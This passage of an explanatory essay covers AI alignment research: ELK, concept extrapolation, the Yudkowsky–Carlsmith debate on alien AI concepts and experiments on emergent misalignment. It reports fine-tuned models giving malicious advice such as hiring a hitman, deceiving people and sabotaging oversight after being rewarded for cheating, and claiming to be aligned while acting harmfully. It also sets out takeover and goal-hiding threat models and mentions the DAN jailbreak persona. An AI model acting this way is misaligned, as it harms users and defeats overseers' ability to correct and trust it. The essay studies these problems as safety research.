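In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either in solving the problem or in understanding why it is hard. The Alignment Research Center has since turned to a broader goal. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* still uses the vault example, but the aim is to detect when the predictor expects footage of a diamond for an unusual reason, which might be tampering. This wouldn't require a complete translation of the predictor's concepts.

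The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now wants to explain mathematically why a trained network behaves as it does. A test of such an explanation is whether researchers can use it to estimate the network's average behaviour as accurately as they could by running the network on many sample inputs. A researcher wrote on ARC's website that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. ARC has fairly general methods that compete with sampling on one class of problems, averages of random products, but these are much simpler than trained language models.

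Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can calculate the rate by analysing how the model works. If researchers could explain why a model's answers are accurate in training, they could predict when the answers would stop being accurate. For example, a model might give true answers only when it classifies its situation as training. Such an explanation would be directly relevant to the vault, because a human simulator's answers are accurate in training for the wrong reason.

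The plan depends on every computation having a good explanation, and on finding explanations for neural networks being practical. Christiano thinks the first is very likely, but the second is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

It is unclear how an automatic search for explanations would make the right trade-offs, such as when to look for a general reason behind many separate facts. A reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* compares this to ordinary training. A network doesn't have room to memorise that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, and one could likewise have doubted that training would find the underlying theory. The comparison makes the plan more plausible, but searching for explanations could still be much harder than searching for accurate predictions.

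### The happiness of ghosts

The vault problem assumes that the diamond exists, but John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* concerns values whose objects may not exist. He imagines someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do for her.

Wentworth traces the difficulty to two facts about what people value. They care about how the world actually is, including the lives of strangers they will never meet. But they define what they care about using concepts from their own model of the world, such as PERSON and TREE, rather than arrangements of molecules. An AI system that adopts a person's model will make that person's mistakes. If it uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

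Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low if the news shows mass graves, but she doesn't notice massacres that the pictures leave out. The system could conclude that she prefers massacres to go unreported. Like the human simulator, it would have learned what she believes about the worlds rather than what is true of them.

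Some concepts, such as TREE, should survive a change of model, because they track patterns that even a very different intelligence could discover. In later work on natural latents, Wentworth tries to identify these concepts. It is harder to tell whether a concept like HONOUR would survive than it is for TREE or GHOST, because it isn't obvious what in the world HONOUR would have to match.

### Extending a concept when it breaks down

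Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, studies the same kind of breakdown, which he calls "model splintering". His proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend a concept safely to situations where its original definition no longer works. *Concept extrapolation key posts* gives the extreme example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

Armstrong points out in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that an old concept can have more than one successor. Physicists changed their concept of energy when they adopted relativity, but they still had only one. But the everyday idea of temperature led both to a physical quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and to the study of how people feel heat and cold. De Blanc's agent might have to choose between these two, and if its job is to keep people comfortable, the physical quantity may be the wrong one.

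Armstrong's approach is to generate several candidate successors and ask people which one they meant. Suppose an AI system learns from pictures of smiling people captioned "happy" and frowning people captioned "sad". The training labels fit both the faces and the captions. If the system later sees a frowning person captioned "happy", it has to find out whether the face or the caption matters.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe an algorithm for this, called ACE:

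1. Train two classifiers that both give the correct labels on the original pictures.
2. Show them new, unlabelled pictures and find those on which they are most likely to disagree.
3. Train them to disagree more confidently on those pictures, while staying correct on the original ones.
4. Use a few labelled examples from the new situation to choose between them.

If one classifier gives a new picture a 20 per cent chance of being "happy" and the other gives it 70 per cent, the probability that the first classifier answers "sad" and the second "happy" is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For another picture that both rate at 90 per cent, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the algorithm would select only the first picture. The researcher has to set a minimum share of new pictures on which the classifiers should disagree. With 1,000 pictures and a minimum of 10 per cent, the algorithm trains the classifiers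 to disagree on 100.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version in a video game where the agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. ACE explored 50 of the test levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals, one for each description. One version of the agent then pursued both goals, and another pursued the coin after a person chose between two pictures.

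| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE agent pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the coin | 71.7% |

The standard agent did little better than the simple program, and it sometimes kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. In one such level, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. A single choice by a person seems to have changed the agent's goal. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised in the new levels for 100,000 steps before the test, which may explain part of the difference. The algorithm was proprietary, and its own developers ran the test.

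The 2025 tests covered six sets of images and texts. ACE did well when the researchers' assumption about disagreement was roughly right. When they assumed that the two concepts differed on at least 50 per cent of the new examples, ACE beat the other methods whenever that was true, but did badly when the concepts differed less often. Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem much like the vault, in which a language model has to tell real successes from tampered measurements. It was competitive with existing methods without using the measurements that might have been tampered with.

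*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports similar sensitivity in methods that, like ACE, learn several hypotheses from the same labels. Using the second-best choice in the set-up lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and adding more hypotheses didn't solve the problem.

In all these tests, people recognise both candidates, which might not be true in an ontological crisis. Anyone can tell a smile from a caption, or a coin from a wall. If the candidates were two functions of quantum fields, a person might have no basis for choosing. Armstrong says no theory shows that concept extrapolation must work or that it must fail. He is somewhat encouraged that people extended "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although its authors hadn't intended that.

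### Do language models face the same problem?

Developers shape a language model's behaviour with examples, human feedback and written principles rather than by writing a utility function, so De Blanc's crisis is unlikely in its original form. A model that has learned quantum physics from text has also learned how people talk about warm rooms, and it can use either without giving up the other. Developers also do most of this shaping after the model has learned to predict text, when many of its concepts have already formed.

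Human feedback, however, brings back the difficulty with the vault, because people reward what they believe happened. In a well-known experiment from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and training reinforced that instead. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct for such mistakes by modelling what the evaluator believes. They write the true value of a piece of behaviour and the evaluator's feedback as

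value = Σ λᵢRᵢ and feedback = Σ εᵢRᵢ

where Rᵢ is how much the evaluator likes feature i, λᵢ is how far the feature is really present, and εᵢ is how far she believes it is. For the robot hand, let the only feature be GRASPED, with R = 1. The hand missed the ball, so λ = 0, but the evaluator was fooled, so ε = 1 and her feedback is 1. An ordinary learner would assign that 1 to hovering in front of the ball. A learner that knew ε could assign it to grasping.

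Nobody has a full list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré prove that an approximate model of the evaluator can be enough if a linear map takes the model's features to the evaluator's in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest building the approximate model from a large pretrained model, and point to sparse autoencoders as a precedent for the linear map. The map resembles de Blanc's φ. Their proposal is theoretical and has not yet been tested in experiments.

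Goals written in ordinary words can also break down. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of values will eventually stop fitting the world that AI systems help to create. For example, developers might train a model to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Once the model can give clear explanations that don't match its internal processing, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful. Similarly, it may be unclear whether a user has really consented if she agreed only because the system had cultivated her trust. Spizzirri thinks that retraining on new human preferences won't help, because people express them in the old vocabulary.

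That conclusion is too strong, since Spizzirri explains both distinctions in plain English. Developers could already add them to a model's written principles, and Spizzirri's argument addresses only specifications that nobody keeps revising. Enforcing the new principle is harder. A person who reads two clear explanations usually can't tell which one is faithful, so her feedback will reward whichever looks more faithful.

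Christiano and colleagues were already concerned about this in 2021. They worried more that a model's concepts might differ from people's in messy ways, which don't fit neatly into higher and lower levels, than that a model might replace objects with atoms. They thought language models might do some of their reasoning with such concepts, although researchers disagree about how alien an AI system's concepts are likely to be. A model that did could still talk fluently about diamonds and robbers, and people would find it hard to tell whether it was reporting what it represents or predicting what a person would say.

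## Does safe AI have to think in human concepts?

A language model can explain what honesty is and still deceive people, who may be unable to tell. Debates about whether AI systems think in human concepts often run three questions together:

1. Does the system have the human concept?
2. Do its goals use that concept?
3. Can people verify the answers?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of an AI system that wants to maximise paperclips and means by "paperclip" exactly what people mean. Its goal uses a human concept, but the system would still be unsafe in charge. Having human concepts is therefore not enough to make an AI safe, and researchers disagree about whether it is necessary.

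### The case for alien thought

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought AI systems don't build their thoughts from the concepts people use. He doubted that people would find anything they could translate inside GPT-3, an early language model, even if they could see past the numbers.

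Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guesses that this belief accounts for most of the difference between Yudkowsky's views and his own. He works out its consequences in a deliberately simplified argument:

1. People will build AI agents that pursue goals and are so powerful that humans have no bargaining power against them.
2. Nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into the terms in which these agents think.
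3. An agent's goals are in its own terms, so nobody can give it human values or make it follow instructions as people mean them.
4. When a very powerful agent pursues a goal that only roughly matches the human one, the mismatch eventually becomes fatal. For example, an agent that wants to keep "humans" around may replace people with something cheaper that fits its own concept.

Therefore, humanity doesn't survive.

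Wentworth says the second premise is the oversimplified one. A translation probably exists, but it may be very long in the agent's own terms, so developers would have to specify it very precisely. Training has to find one candidate among about a million if the translation takes 20 bits to pick out, and one among about 10⁶⁰ if it takes 200 bits.

If human concepts don't translate into an AI's concepts, Wentworth considers a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable. Interpretability research would find only weak correlations, and AI agents would have a reason to hide their goals until people could no longer stop them. If most human concepts do translate, and the translations are fairly short, nearly all the technical approaches to alignment become possible again. Wentworth expects this outcome, in line with his work on natural latents, but gives Yudkowsky's view about a 10 to 20 per cent chance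 of being right.

### Electrons, actions and the self

Yudkowsky took a more moderate position in a comment on Wentworth's post. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because the concept ELECTRON helps predict the natural world. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts of actions and what they make possible, and the least overlap in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on how the thinker itself works.

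One of Yudkowsky's examples of a reflective concept is EASY TO UNDERSTAND. Nothing in the environment is easy in itself, and an AI system may have nothing like human effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky also counts human values as heavily reflective, along with corrigibility (roughly, a system's acceptance of correction and shutdown). Another commenter explained that values are reflective because people care about pain, delight and control over their own futures, whereas a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the world needs to consider itself only if it is blue.

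A learner can still acquire a reflective concept from outside. One reader argued that someone who met intelligent aliens could learn to predict what they find easy, or what they value, without sharing their minds. A second reader expected any system that predicts human behaviour well to represent human values explicitly, because treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them. This objection is particularly strong for language models, which learn from text in which people describe their own efforts, pains and wishes. But the second reader saw little reason to expect the system to adopt those values. A model could use the concept HUMAN VALUES to predict people without holding those values, much as a detective can use a murderer's motive without sharing it.

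The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* divides concepts differently. It predicts that an AI system with perceptual concepts such as DOG and TABLE will keep them as it becomes more capable, because there may be no better way to identify dogs. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien. People have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics since ancient Greece, but not their concept of a dog. The essay also predicts that AI systems will invent many specialised concepts, like PAWN in chess, that nobody would think of without the activity they serve.

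The essay and Yudkowsky could both be right about physics, since a system might keep ELECTRON and add concepts that no physicist has. Neither offers measurements. AlphaZero partly fits both predictions, because it learned many concepts that chess players already had, but researchers couldn't explain much of what its later layers did.

Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably make an AI system pursue a human concept, even if the concept has a short translation, and he guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either. He puts his hopes in other methods, such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and giving it a new target. So neither thinks that having the right concept would be enough to give a system the right goal.

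### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith responds to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, but was speaking for himself. He summarises the book's main argument as follows:

1. Current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. What these systems want most will be a world that is almost worthless by human standards.
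3. Superintelligent systems will be able to take over the world and get what they want.

Therefore, if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, the result will be a world that is almost worthless by human standards.

Carlsmith questions the first premise because of pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human text. The model needs to understand words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" before developers start shaping its behaviour, so these concepts are available as motives. By contrast, evolution couldn't make early humans aim directly at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith accepts that a model may understand a concept without caring about it, but thinks early understanding makes caring more likely.

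He adds that fairly simple training has produced assistants that mostly behave well in new situations. Anyone who counts strange behaviour by chatbots as evidence that alignment is hard should also count its absence as evidence that alignment is easier. A commenter replied that good behaviour today is weak evidence, because even a system that cared only about reward would behave well while people could control it.

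Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI motives will be alien. His main objection is that catastrophe doesn't follow:

1. If a system has alien motives, it will behave strangely on some inputs.
2. A system that follows instructions is safe if it behaves acceptably on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning situations in which it could escape control or seize power.
3. Strange behaviour on some inputs needn't occur on the dangerous ones, and it needn't involve seeking power.

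Therefore, alien motives don't by themselves imply catastrophe.

He imagines two AI systems that are both honest throughout training. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The second system is safe if the two concepts also match in the dangerous cases. Two people can likewise disagree about whether some far-fetched example counts as a lie and both be trustworthy in practice.

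The argument depends on how the system uses the concept. Carlsmith concedes that an AI system with slightly wrong values might ruin the world if it reshaped everything to satisfy them. But he wants systems to use HONESTY to reject dishonest actions, without trying to maximise honesty in the world. An image classifier can recognise cats in new photographs even if the image it would score as most catlike is bizarre. Others have argued that slightly wrong values lead to disaster, but he says nobody has shown this for slightly wrong corrigibility.

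### When a planner looks for the gaps

The best reply to Carlsmith is that a capable planner searches for plans that achieve its task, so it doesn't meet dangerous inputs at random. If a constraint blocks the most effective plans, the planner looks for the nearest one that the constraint allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SCHMONESTY wrongly allows one dishonest plan in 10,000. A system will almost certainly reject any single dishonest plan, but if it considers 100,000 of them, about ten will pass, and it may choose one of those if dishonesty helps with the task.

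A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made the related objection that developers mostly reward AI systems for completing tasks, so rules against lying or resisting shutdown may be only outer constraints on a planner that is working against them. The commenter would prefer to make keeping people in control the system's main aim, so that no other goal conflicts with the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations unlike its training, simply because it would have more options.

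Carlsmith accepts that constraints are hard to make robust, but points out that human concepts have gaps too. A system with a perfectly human concept of lying might still take over without telling a lie. Alien concepts add uncertainty about where the gaps are. He suggests limiting a system's opportunities to do harm, testing it thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it more freedom, and continuing to train it on the tasks it will actually do.

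These measures are more plausible for systems somewhat more capable than today's than for a superintelligence with countless ways to take over. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in systems smarter than people, and hopes that AI systems of intermediate ability will help researchers find an alternative. He has shown that an AI system needn't share human concepts exactly to be safe, though the match has to be closer when the system can search more options.

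### From bad code to a bad character

Experiments on language models show that a system can have a human concept without behaving as people hoped. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws and no warning to the user. On similar tasks afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

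The model also gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for a newer model, GPT-4.1, was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Training on the same insecure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the examples asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. They also produced broad misalignment with number sequences full of numbers such as 666 and 911, although the effect was strongest when the test questions had a format similar to the training examples.

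What GPT-4o learned from fine-tuning on code spread to murder, tyranny and bad medical advice, which would be surprising if its concepts were thoroughly alien. People would call the common element malice. GPT-4o could presumably recognise malice before fine-tuning, when it answered the same questions harmlessly, so having the concept didn't determine whether it would avoid malice or act on it.

### What researchers found inside the models

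Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from some of the model's pretraining text, then followed these steps:

1. They gave the model 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much each feature's average activity changed.
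2. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
3. They strengthened these features one at a time in the original model, to see which made it misaligned.
4. They weakened the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models, to see whether the misalignment went away.

Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful, called "toxic persona", could make the original model misaligned or suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The model seems to have learned a general idea of a bad character from human writing, and fine-tuning then made that idea more active.

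Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one of them produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. The researchers chose candidate features whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as manipulation or sarcasm, which could make the features look more human than they are. But only about a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment, and 50 features per model, picked at random from the same lists of changed features, had almost no effect.

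They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Stories about villains may misalign a model less than examples in which the assistant itself gives villainous answers, though the model-written phrasing may also matter.

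Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested more directly whether the bad character existed before the harmful training. He gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the same answer twice, describing the answer's author once as reckless and once as careful, so the difference in activations came from the description of the author. For each of four subjects, he summarised these differences as four directions. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where random directions would score 0.0008 and identical sets 1.

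He then removed the directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. In the toy example, the activation (3, 1, 2) scores 3.4 on the BRIDGE direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting 3.4 times the direction leaves (0.96, 1, −0.72), which scores zero, so the model can no longer use that direction. With the persona directions removed, the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

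This is good evidence that fine-tuning used something the model already had. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked learning altogether, not just generalisation to other behaviour. Nadaf tested only one model, which its developers had already trained as an assistant, so he can't say whether the directions came from pretraining.

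Fine-tuning may do more than switch a model from one character to another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment (2026)* argues that it also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Misaligned models gave less stable answers when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. If this argument is right, the misalignment is partly a human-like villain and partly a breakdown in how the model represents characters.

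### Knowing the truth and saying something else

A model can also retain correct information while learning to contradict it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but otherwise harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The share of its answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned was 4 per cent after training on slightly wrong mathematics and more than 60 per cent after training on the most obviously wrong mathematics. When it had to write out an answer, the fine-tuned model gave wrong ones, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned the right answers a higher probability.

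They then taught the model a single false claim about each of 12 recent events, using two kinds of training data. One came from a model instructed to assert the claim and never admit it was false. The other described a world in which the claim was true. The second kind usually made the model believe the claim, and it caused less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 claims. Among models that had only learned to assert a claim, those that still represented the truth more strongly tended to be more misaligned (r = 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another), although a claim about Pluto didn't fit the pattern.

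Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between what a model represents and what it outputs causes the misalignment, but their measurements are mixed. In the tests on single claims, a truthfulness probe separated true from false statements best in the most misaligned models. In the earlier tests, the probe separated them less well as the answers got worse and misalignment increased, and only the multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the true answers. The cause is therefore uncertain, but the experiments show that a model can represent the right answer and learn to give another.

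### Can people tell?

Asking a model about itself isn't a reliable test of whether it is misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, but others produced harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned AI systems.

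Inspecting the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues screened their false claims with a safety classifier, which flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any set, and a language model, which flagged at most 1.2 per cent. The same screens caught between 76 and 99 per cent of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The researchers also measured the data against persona vectors, which are directions in the model's activations for traits such as dishonesty. From these they could tell that the claims were false, but not which kind of data would do more damage.

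A misaligned model can still misbehave after it appears to be repaired. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in a misaligned model with about 200 harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment (2026)* reports that later training on harmless data, like other common remedies, can hide the problem from general tests, while the model still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the original harmful data. Developers therefore need to test a repaired model on prompts like these.

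### Does reinforcement learning change the concepts?

Reinforcement learning rewards results, so in principle it could lead a model to replace human concepts with others that earn more reward. Wang and colleagues used it to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a score carries much less information than a written example. The researchers infer that a broadly misaligned character is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

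The original o3-mini's written reasoning often included reminders that it was ChatGPT. After reinforcement learning, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that users had invented to get round chatbots' rules. The training in this experiment moved the model from one recognisably human character towards another.

Longer training may have other effects. The models became less coherent as training went on, and Wang and colleagues chose versions from before incoherence passed a set limit, so we can learn little from their results about any later drift away from human thought. When they rewarded cheating on real coding tasks, the model didn't become broadly misaligned, but it deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more often. The odd vocabulary in o3's reasoning shows that a model's words can drift, but its concepts don't necessarily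 change with them.

Carlsmith observed in 2025 that when AI systems misbehaved, they mostly did so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task, staying helpful or surviving. He thinks training could instead lead a system to pursue some alien correlate of reward. A good test would be to track a concept such as HONESTY through lengthy reinforcement learning, as researchers have tracked features through pretraining, and check whether the model still uses it to choose its actions.

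### What depends on the answers

When a model shares human concepts, interpretability researchers can search for them. Wang and colleagues could recognise the toxic persona feature because people know what a villain is. The feature sometimes revealed misalignment before their behavioural tests did, and they propose monitoring such features as an early warning. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects this direct inspection to break down if capable systems come to reason with new physics or specialised concepts of their own. Such a system could try to explain itself, but people might be like someone in the year 500 listening to a modern physicist explain electronics, and they would find it hard to spot a lie.

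Human oversight depends on whose judgement a system follows. Wentworth imagines an AI system that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict whether a manager would approve of a plan by simulating her, without using the concept APPROVAL. One reader of his post saw no problem, since the system could always work out what people would say. Another replied that this works only while there is a real person to predict. If the system acts where nobody is watching, it predicts the approval of whatever stand-in for her it learned in training, which may differ from her in ways that no earlier test revealed.

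A reader also objected that a system with no grasp of human concepts couldn't learn from human science, so it would have to rediscover physics by slow experiment. This is a good argument that translation wouldn't fail completely, but it doesn't remove the worry about oversight, because a system could understand every physics textbook and still have a poor stand-in for the manager.

Written principles work only if the answer to all three questions is yes. A developer who tells a model to be honest needs it to understand the word, to act on it and to keep doing so when nobody can check. Carlsmith's plan has four parts: get the system to follow instructions where it can do no serious harm, make sure that it isn't faking, learn to predict how it will behave in dangerous situations, and give it instructions that rule out seizing power. A shared vocabulary doesn't show that the system isn't faking,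 but it helps most with the last part, because the instructions have to mean the same thing to the system as to the people who wrote them.

The experiments on fine-tuning also suggest that principles can't be judged apart from the examples used to teach them. Training on insecure code had different effects depending on whether the user had asked for it, so a model may learn more from what its training examples imply about its character than from its stated principles. Training a model to profess something it still represents as false may also cause harm. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got better results with a coherent account that the model could believe, but they tested factual claims, and moral principles may work differently.
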